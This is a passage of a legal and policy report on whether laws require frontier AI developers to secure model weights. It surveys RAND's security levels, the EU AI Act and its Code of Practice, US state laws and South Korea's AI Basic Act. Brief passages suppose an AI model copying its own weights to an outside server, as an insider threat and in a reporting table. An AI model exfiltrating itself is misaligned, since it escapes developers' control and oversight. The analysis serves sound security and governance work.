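# Do South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom require frontier AI developers to secure model weights?

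## Frontier model weights and what counts as a duty to secure them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They start out more or less random, and a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The finished weights are stored in a file, which software uses to compute the model's response to each prompt. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. Some governments now regulate how companies protect these files, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

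### Why a copy matters

Training makes a frontier model expensive to create. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are old now, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Someone who steals the weights avoids this expense and, according to RAND, needs only two more things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture. RAND put the cost of that computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. Estimates put GPT-4's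 weights in the terabytes, which would be slow to download but would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

The developer also has no control over a copy and cannot recall or correct it. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can screen their requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this when someone runs a copy elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training is part of the weights, but a person who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could strip a model's safeguards in this way and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

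The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND had counted one definite leak of a model then near the frontier and a second, arguable one, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two findings are compatible if leaks don't count as thefts, and both models apparently got out through people with authorised access rather than through a break-in. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state hacking operations they knew of had never become public.

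### What securing weights involves

Developers secure weights by limiting which people and programs can reach them (access control), vetting and monitoring staff (insider safeguards), guarding buildings and machines (physical security), and encrypting the file in storage, in transit and, where the hardware allows, in use. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessed passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, and warned that a strong defence against one does not make up for a gap in another. It grouped the defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

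| Level | Attacker whom the system can probably stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login, encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, logging of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that resists copying, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
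| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The main update since then is the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by a non-profit task force with members from AI companies, data centres and government. TheCSL5 design assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It puts the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. A physical cap on the flow of data out of an enclave is meant to stop the weights from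 leaving even if every other defence fails. The task force leaves open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough without government help. It aims to make SL5 available to companies by 2028 or 2029, so a law requiring it today would be ahead of the industry's own timetable.

RAND's interviewees largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the two highest levels, SL4 and SL5. Some believed SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the low tens. A statute that calls for "appropriate" security is therefore fairly clear about what protection against ordinary criminals requires, but it gives developers almost no guidance on defending against a foreign intelligence service.

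Weights are nonetheless easier to regulate than the methods behind a model, because they form a large, distinct file that few staff need to read in full. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to these methods. It notes that knowledge of them is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of it. A duty to secure weights does not cover most of this knowledge.

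### When a rule counts as a duty to secure weights

AI laws and policies often mention security in general terms that are easy to mistake for a duty to secure model weights. Five questions determine whether a rule obliges a developer to secure them.

1. Is the rule binding? A statute binds, and so does a regulation that a minister makes under it. A guideline, an international declaration or a company's own policy does not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws on the policies of twelve companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and South Korea's Naver, and lists weight security as one of the common elements. Policies of this kind are voluntary commitments: public promises by a company or government that no court or regulator can enforce as such.

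2. Whom does it cover? Legislators often identify frontier developers by training compute, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the count of calculations that training takes. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOPs. If no company in the country has trained a model that large, the duty may bind nobody at home. A security law for telephone networks or government suppliers may reach an AI developer only by accident.

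3. Does it name weights, or reach them by necessary implication? The way to tell is to imagine a developer that complies in full and leaves the weights unprotected. If that is possible, the rule does not reach weights. A duty to prevent theft of the model passes, although the word "weights" is absent, because the weights are what a thief would take. A duty to "manage risks" fails if testing and content filters would be enough to satisfy it.

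4. Does it set a standard? The standard may be a list of controls, a result (such as resistance to the attackers of SL3) or a general measure such as "reasonable" security, which a regulator or a court can fill in later. A rule that merely requires a developer to have a security policy leaves the content to the developer.

5. Can anyone enforce it? Some authority needs the power to find out whether a developer complies and the power to do something about it if not.

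A rule counts as a duty to secure model weights only if it is binding and covers weights, no matter how detailed it is. A binding rule that covers weights but lacks a standard or an enforcer still counts, though it is a weak duty.

Evidence from other industries gives some support for asking the last two questions. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a working regime needs an institution with authority and expertise, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and more security gaps remained. These case studies come from a single country, so they cannot show that a Korean or Japanese regime would fail for the same reasons, but they do give a reason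 to examine more than whether a law mentions weights.

### Protection, disclosure and reporting

Laws can impose three kinds of binding duty concerning the security of model weights, and only a protection duty requires developers to keep the weights secure. A disclosure duty requires them to publish or file a description of how they secure the weights. A reporting duty requires them to tell an authority after someone has stolen the weights or gained access to them without permission. One of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketch for the United States includes all three. It would require developers of high-risk general-purpose AI to adopt security standards against theft (protection), submit a security plan to a government institute (disclosure) and report incidents (reporting). This regime is a proposal, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois already have laws that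 name model weights.

A developer with poor security can satisfy a duty that requires only disclosure by describing that security accurately. Publication may still shame the company into improving, or give customers and investors a reason to ask questions, but the law sets no minimum standard. A reporting duty applies only after someone has gained unauthorized access to the weights. A prompt report can warn other developers and let a government prepare for misuse, but it cannot retrieve the weights. Counting all these rules together as "laws on weight security" would make the legal protection of weights look much stronger than it is.

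### Why openly released weights fall outside

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it, so a duty to keep weights secure has no use in that case. The risks remain, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as spreading across borders irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. Theft creates much the same danger, a comparison the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also draws. For published weights, however, the remedy has to come before release, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or else through a rule on whether the developer may release the model at all.

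Without a rule restricting release, a duty to secure weights covers only the models that developers choose to keep closed. The law may require a company to protect a file from theft while leaving it free to post the same file on the internet the next day. This is odd but coherent, since a developer can weigh the risks of a release in advance and a thief will not.

### Why a missing national law could matter internationally

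Customary international law consists of rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Showing that such a rule exists requires evidence of state practice, which is what states do, say and decline to do, and of *opinio juris*, a state's belief that it acts because international law requires or permits it. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, counts legislation as practice and, in certain circumstances, inaction, but not the conduct of private companies. Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, judged by effort rather than outcome. Christina Voigt's *Doing the Utmost* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) explains that the International Court of Justice, in its 2025 opinion on climate change, treated due diligence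 as the standard for judging how a state meets some other obligation, such as the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, rather than as an obligation in itself. Where such an obligation exists, the state must have laws and enforcement to regulate private companies, and it may be responsible if it fails to do so.

If a major AI country has no law requiring developers to secure frontier model weights, that is evidence against the claim that states are coming to accept a duty to secure them. But if a wider duty to prevent harm from AI already binds that country, the missing law might breach it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for such a wider duty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They hold that the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction in the face of grave harm, combines with the human right to life to oblige states to regulate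 AI's threat to human survival. Their argument is not settled law, and they acknowledge that the exact legal contours of the precautionary principle remain in dispute. It also concerns human extinction, and further steps would be needed to extend it to the security of a company's servers.

South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom are a useful test of the claim that states are converging on a duty to secure frontier model weights, because all three have national AI policies and have publicly backed promises about AI safety. Did the law of any of them, as it stood in early December 2026, require frontier developers to secure their weights, disclose how they do so, or report a theft? If there are gaps, how do they affect the claim?

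## Laws that name model weights: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to secure the most capable models, including their weights. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they secure weights and to follow what they publish. In early December 2026, only the EU and California laws were in effect. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

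### The EU's duty of "adequate" protection

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of models with "systemic risk". This is the risk that the most advanced capabilities will cause serious harm across the EU market, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

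Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The provision does not use the word "weights", but it necessarily covers them. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the protection should run, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", which would include the months of training before any customer uses the model. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but create no duties of their own.

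The article's only standard is "adequate", and developers cannot tell from that which security measures they need. Article 55(2) therefore allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted one, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk.

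### What the Code of Practice adds on weights

A company that signs the chapter must first name the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That is close to the attacker in RAND's SL3. Insiders include AI models, since a model might copy its own weights out of the company. The list must also cover "other expected threat actors", so the company largely decides whether to include a foreign intelligence service.

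An appendix then sets out measures for "unreleased model parameters" (parameters are, for this purpose, the weights). The company must:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy;
- control access to those devices and receive an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it does not manage;
- encrypt the weights in transit and in storage, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security;
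- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not retain them;
- protect them during use with special hardware, where appropriate;
- admit only necessary staff to data centres and inspect the sites for intruders.

The company also checks the background of anyone who might gain access to the weights, limits how many people can reach them directly, and reviews permissions at least every six months. It limits how fast data can leave through software connected to the weights. It may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

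The security commitment ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it also means that as open models improve, the commitment stops applying to some closed ones. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption, so a developer that relies on the exemption is counting on the regulator to interpret "adequate" the same way.

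Signatories must also give the regulator, the Commission's AI Office, a report on each new model that covers their security. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or slightly later if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The report describes the attackers the company is defending against, its defences, and how closely these match outside guidance, such as RAND's report on securing weights, which the Code gives as an example. Companies can redact the report only on the basis of national security law. They publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

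Article 55(1)(c) requires all providers of these models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of becoming aware of it. They must also report a breach that they suspect "with reasonable likelihood". The Code defines exfiltration to include unauthorised access to the weights as well as their removal, and signatories must report it even if nobody was hurt. A developer that has not signed the Code has more room to argue that a theft without known consequences is not a serious incident.

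### Who signed, and who enforces

The Code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter issue from spring 2026, counted 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to weights.

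Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Article 55 still applies to Meta, so any model it sells in the EU that carries systemic risk needs adequate protection, and Meta has to show that the protection is adequate without relying on the Code.

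The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that went on the market from that date, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. The AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. The EU's first formal amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that it left the duties for general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers on schedule.

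The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models itself and order a company to reduce risks, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. It is unclear whether the office has enough staff to inspect the security of a large AI company. When the Code came out, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety and security chapter wrote that the office would need many more highly qualified staff, and they backed a proposal to expand its safety unit to 100 people.

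### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

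Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or the developer's own staff.

SB 53 imposes a duty to disclose, with a power to hold companies to what they promise, rather than a duty to protect weights. The best argument that it does impose a protection duty rests on the verbs "implement" and "comply with". A developer that promises to encrypt its weights and then fails to do so breaks the law, so encryption has become compulsory for that company. But the developer decides what to promise. If its framework described only a password and a locked door, and it had both, it would have complied with the clause on weights.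 It can also weaken its framework later, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature's findings support reading the law as a disclosure duty, because they give its aim as "more transparency" and leave collective safety to depend partly on the care developers take.

The published description may also lack detail, because a developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Redaction is sensible for weight security, since a full account could help someone steal the weights, but it limits what outsiders can check. The developer must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, although the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

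Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. The EU's 3% would come to $15 million for the same company.

### When a theft in California must be reported

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

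Summaries of the law differ on whether the theft of weights alone counts as an incident. The statute's definition covers unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign agency copies the weights and no one is killed or injured as a result, the developer has nothing to report under this definition. Some of the confusion may come from the act's separate chapter on whistleblowers, where the definition also includes damage to or loss of property. That wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they raise concerns, but it does not extend the company's duty to report.

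A second category of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which can include more than $1 billion in property damage from a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A theft of weights might become reportable this way, but again only after the damage had occurred.

The act requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, but the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but has little revenue would therefore not face this penalty if it failed to report an incident.

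### New York and Illinois

An earlier text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on the State Senate's website, counted theft, inadvertent release or "escape" of model weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the changes as bringing the act into line with California's law. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

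The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same clause on unreleased weights. It also has the same definition of an incident, including death or bodily injury, so the broader trigger is gone. New York is stricter in a few respects:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.
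- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it has happened.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write rules under it. The office may add reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask for more information about weight security. The act does not expressly authorize the office to set a minimum level of security.

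Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the duty to publish and follow a framework. The act's thresholds, weights clause and definition of an incident match California's, while its 72-hour deadline and penalties match New York's.

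Illinois adds an annual audit, also from 2028. A large developer must hire an independent auditor and show it the unredacted framework and any other material the audit requires. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an outsider to check regularly whether a company does what it has promised for its weights. But a company with modest promises could pass every year, because the auditor measures it against its own framework.

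### The four laws compared

The table applies the five questions from the previous section and then sorts each law's duties by kind.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, since August 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Whom does it cover? | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOPs | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOPs; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California |
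| Does it reach weights? | Yes, by implication; the Code names them | Yes, by name, if unreleased | Yes, by name, if unreleased | Yes, by name, if unreleased |
| Does it set a standard? | "Adequate" protection, with detail in the Code | The developer's own | The developer's own | The developer's own |
| Who can enforce it? | AI Office; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
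| Protection duty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disclosure duty | Through the Code, mainly to the AI Office | Yes, to the public | Yes, to the public | Yes, to the public |
| Reporting duty after theft | "Serious incidents"; five days under the Code | Only after death, injury or catastrophic harm; 15 days | Same trigger as California; 72 hours | Same trigger as California; 72 hours |

The last three columns are similar because the three state laws use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". A federal statute can override all three, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

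### When EU law binds a Korean, Japanese or British developer

The AI Act can apply to a company that has no office in Europe. According to SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the Act's definition of a provider covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

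A developer in Seoul, Tokyo or London therefore has to protect its weights under EU law if it places its own model on the EU market and the model carries systemic risk. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at 10^25 FLOPs, so its law can cover a model too small for any of the American laws. A British firm that only builds an app on an American company's model would not normally be the model's provider, so the American company would have the security duty.

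The wording of Article 55(1)(d) does not limit the duty to servers in Europe, and such a limit would defeat its purpose. If a Korean developer serves customers in Paris and Busan from the same model, securing only the European copies would not protect the weights, because a thief needs just one copy. Once the duty applies, it should in practice improve the protection of that model everywhere. The AI Office can also order the recall of a model from the EU market, which gives it some leverage over a company with no European assets to seize.

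However, if the same company offers its model only at home, or withholds its most capable model from European customers, Article 55 does not require it to secure that model. Where the duty applies, the AI Office enforces it under EU law, and the company's own government has no part in it.

New York's act can also apply to foreign developers, since it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A Japanese company above both thresholds that offered its model to customers there would have to publish a framework, but it could choose how well to protect the weights.

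## South Korea: Article 32 of the AI Basic Act

South Korea regulates AI mainly through one statute, the AI Basic Act. If the Act required developers to secure model weights, the duty would most likely be in Article 32, which requires companies to manage the risks of the largest AI systems. Article 32 does not mention weights, and a developer could probably comply with it while securing them poorly. The ministry in charge has drafted a more detailed rule, but the draft's provisions on risk, scope and incident reports do not mention weights either.

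### What the Act requires

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers of rules, with the Act at the top. The second layer is the Enforcement Decree, a government order that sets thresholds and procedures. The third is notices from the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), which specify how companies must comply. The fourth is the Ministry's guidelines, which offer methods and examples but are not binding.

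The lower layers matter a great deal because the Act is brief on most subjects. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article that translates the Act's name differently, says the ministry "recalibrated" the Act through its rulemaking.

Article 32 applies to "AI business operators", which include both companies that develop AI and companies that use it in their own services. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission to the ministry from a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, summarises the article's requirements. For any AI within its scope, the company must:

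- identify, assess and mitigate risks across the AI's whole lifecycle;
- set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to AI-related safety incidents;
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The lifecycle includes development and training, so the duty to manage risk applies while finished weights are stored on a company's servers before release. But the article does not list the risks or specify how to mitigate them. Article 32(3) leaves the methods to a ministerial notice.

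No other part of the Act obviously covers weight security. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists the titles of all the Act's articles, and none refers to the security of models. Article 30 concerns support for safety certification, and Article 25 concerns policies to promote AI data centres, where developers would keep their weights.

### The Decree's three conditions

The Enforcement Decree limits Article 32 to AI that meets three conditions at once:

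1. Its training used at least 10^26 FLOPs in total.
2. A company has "constructed and operated" it with the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could do serious damage, on a wide scale, to people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls AI in this category "high-performance" AI. The Act defines a separate category, "high-impact" AI, by use. The English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists ten areas of use, including medical devices, hiring, loans and drinking water, and the government can add others. A small program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-impact AI, while a frontier model used only to write poems might not be.

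The compute threshold is the same as in the American state laws. Companies can measure compute in several ways, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs, according to Baker Botts. A common theoretical estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this method, training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOPs. That is below the threshold, so Article 32 would not apply to the model, although its weights would be very valuable to a thief.

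The second condition may not cover models that a company has trained but not yet launched. If "operated" means in use by customers, Article 32 would not cover a model stolen the week before launch. A company that runs the model internally arguably operates it already, but the wording is unclear. The American laws all refer to "unreleased" weights, since these may belong to a developer's most capable model.

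BSA also notes that neither the Act nor the draft rule makes clear whether the obligations apply to AI models or AI systems. A model is the underlying technology, while a system combines one or more models with other parts to make an application, such as a chatbot. One model can power hundreds of systems. A duty that applied to the model would cover the weights wherever the developer stores them. If the duty applied to the system, a company could more easily argue that it had to make only the chatbot safe.

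### The Draft Notice

The ministry has published at least two drafts of the notice required by Article 32(3). It released the first on 17 September 2025, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025). A later draft, the Draft Notice, was open for comment in August 2026, when BSA asked the ministry to postpone it. It is unclear whether the ministry has since adopted it. If it has not, companies must manage risk under Article 32 but have no binding rule on how to do so.

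#### What counts as a risk

Article 2(1) of the Draft Notice, as quoted by BSA, defines risk as the chance that someone will suffer a violation of life, body or fundamental rights, combined with how severe the harm could be. The Korean wording, which appears in the Korean version of BSA's submission, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), adds that the definition applies across the AI lifecycle.

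The 2026 definition suits weight security better than the one in the 2025 draft. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's summary, the draft covered only technically foreseeable cases in which the *use* of an AI system might violate fundamental rights or threaten public safety. A company could have read that as covering only the use of its own service. The 2026 definition is based on the likelihood of harm, which a theft increases as soon as someone who intends to misuse the model has a copy.

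#### Who takes on the duties

The obligations apply to the developer of AI that meets the three conditions. Under Article 3(1)2 of the Draft Notice, they also apply to a company that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's AI, if the modification causes the AI to meet the conditions. The draft does not define a substantial modification. Under Article 3(2), all training-related computation counts towards the threshold, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but companies may exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities.

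Suppose a second company fine-tunes the model in the example above, adding 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs. The total is now 1.05 × 10^26, so the second company takes on all the Article 32 duties if the other two conditions are met. The original developer has none, because its own version is still below the threshold. BSA objects that the second company would have to assess risks across the whole lifecycle, even though it may know little about the original training data or the model's limitations.

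The rule would also protect weights poorly. Even if Article 32 required the second company to guard its version, a thief could take the original developer's very similar file, which the article would not cover. Such cases may be rare, since few customers can afford that much additional training, but they show that the drafters designed the rule to allocate responsibility for an AI's behaviour rather than to protect every valuable copy.

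### Would a company have to report a theft?

Under Article 2(4) of the Draft Notice, which BSA also quotes, an "AI-related safety incident" occurs when a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause has one of two results: a risk is "actually realized", or public safety suffers serious harm. Article 8(3) then requires three reports to the ministry:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| That an incident has occurred | 24 hours after the company becomes aware of it |
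| The initial response | 7 days after the first report |
| The results, including the cause, the scale of harm, follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence | 15 days after the first report |

The 2025 draft called for a report within seven days of a serious incident, according to Baker Botts. The new first deadline is shorter than New York's 72 hours and the five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows for reporting a theft of weights. The new deadline applies to such a theft only if the theft counts as an incident.

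A theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone seems not to count. One part of the definition requires a risk to be "actually realized". If risk means the likelihood and severity of harm, it is realized when the harm happens. Copying the weights makes harm more likely but does not itself injure anyone's life or body. The alternative, "serious harm to public safety", also requires harm that has already arisen.

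The second reason is that a theft may not have the kind of cause the definition requires, because the AI has not malfunctioned when a spy copies a file. A failure of the company's security might count as a "similar cause". BSA seems to accept something like this, since it remarks that many AI safety incidents involve security vulnerabilities or malicious exploitation. But the definition also requires a harmful result, so a harmless theft is not reportable even if the cause is read broadly.

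Some cases are harder:

| Event | Malfunction or similar cause? | Has harm occurred? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign agency copies the weights and has not yet used them | Doubtful | No | Apparently not |
| A model copies its own weights to an outside server, with no further consequences | Probably | No | Apparently not |
| A thief uses a copy in a cyberattack that kills hospital patients | Doubtful | Yes | Arguable |
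| A thief extracts private data from the model and publishes it | Doubtful | Yes, to privacy | Arguable |

A company might argue that the first case is reportable because fundamental rights include property, which, as BSA points out, Article 23 of the Korean constitution protects. Stealing a developer's weights would then infringe its property rights, so the risk would be realised as soon as the theft occurred. This argument fits the words "fundamental rights", but it would turn a rule about the dangers of AI into one that makes a company report its own loss. It would also have to overcome the problem of causation. The ministry could adopt this interpretation, though a company that failed to report a harmless theft would have a good defence.

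Even in the hospital case, the developer may not know that the attackers used its model, since nobody running a stolen copy has any reason to tell it. Under the Draft Notice, the reporting period begins only when the company becomes aware of the incident. Early notice of the theft would be more useful to the government than a report after someone has traced the attack. Other Korean laws, on network security and the protection of industrial technology, may require developers to report the theft, but Article 32 apparently does not.

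BSA wants the ministry to narrow the definition further to specified harms, such as death, serious physical injury or major property damage. That would rule out most arguments for reporting a theft that causes no harm. California's definition has a similar limit, although it names the theft of weights.

### The guidelines

The ministry released its safety guidelines for Article 32 on the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* lists their subjects: which AI and which companies the article covers, how to find and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, continuous monitoring, incident response, and how to submit results. Weight security is not on this list, though the guidelines could mention it as a way to reduce risk. Any such mention would be advice, because the guidelines are a reference to help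 companies comply with the law.

The ministry has also published advice on AI security, including "AI Security Guidelines" dated 10 December 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *South Korea*). In July 2026 it issued two more guidelines, one on security threats in AI environments and one on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The ministry said that it was increasingly difficult to deal with AI threats using conventional security frameworks, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026). This advice may help developers protect their weights, but guidelines alone cannot create a legal duty to do so.

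The guidelines could still have some legal weight indirectly. If the minister accused a company of failing to mitigate a risk, any guidelines the company had ignored would be evidence of what a careful developer does. But this would matter only if Article 32 requires the company to address theft of model weights.

The Act's separate duties for high-impact AI come slightly closer to addressing security. The ministry's 2025 draft guidelines, as summarised by Bae, Kim & Lee, include "secure algorithm design and system development" among the measures to protect users. The draft notice on these duties asks for designs that resist adversarial manipulation, such as inputs crafted to fool the AI. According to Baker Botts, the measures complement the privacy and cybersecurity duties in other laws. The measures protect the people who use an AI system or whom it judges, and a hospital's diagnostic system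 can meet that aim even if someone copies its weights.

### Does reducing risk mean guarding the weights?

Whether Article 32 contains a protection duty depends on how far the word "mitigate" reaches.

Article 32 can be read to require developers to protect model weights. A developer has to look for risks from training onwards, and theft is an obvious risk for a frontier model. A risk assessment that relied on the model's trained refusals would be incomplete if it ignored the chance that a thief would remove them. The 2026 definition of risk supports this reading because it does not require the harm to come from the company's own service. The law also does not have to name theft to cover it, just as a duty to keep a factory safe covers fire without mentioning it.

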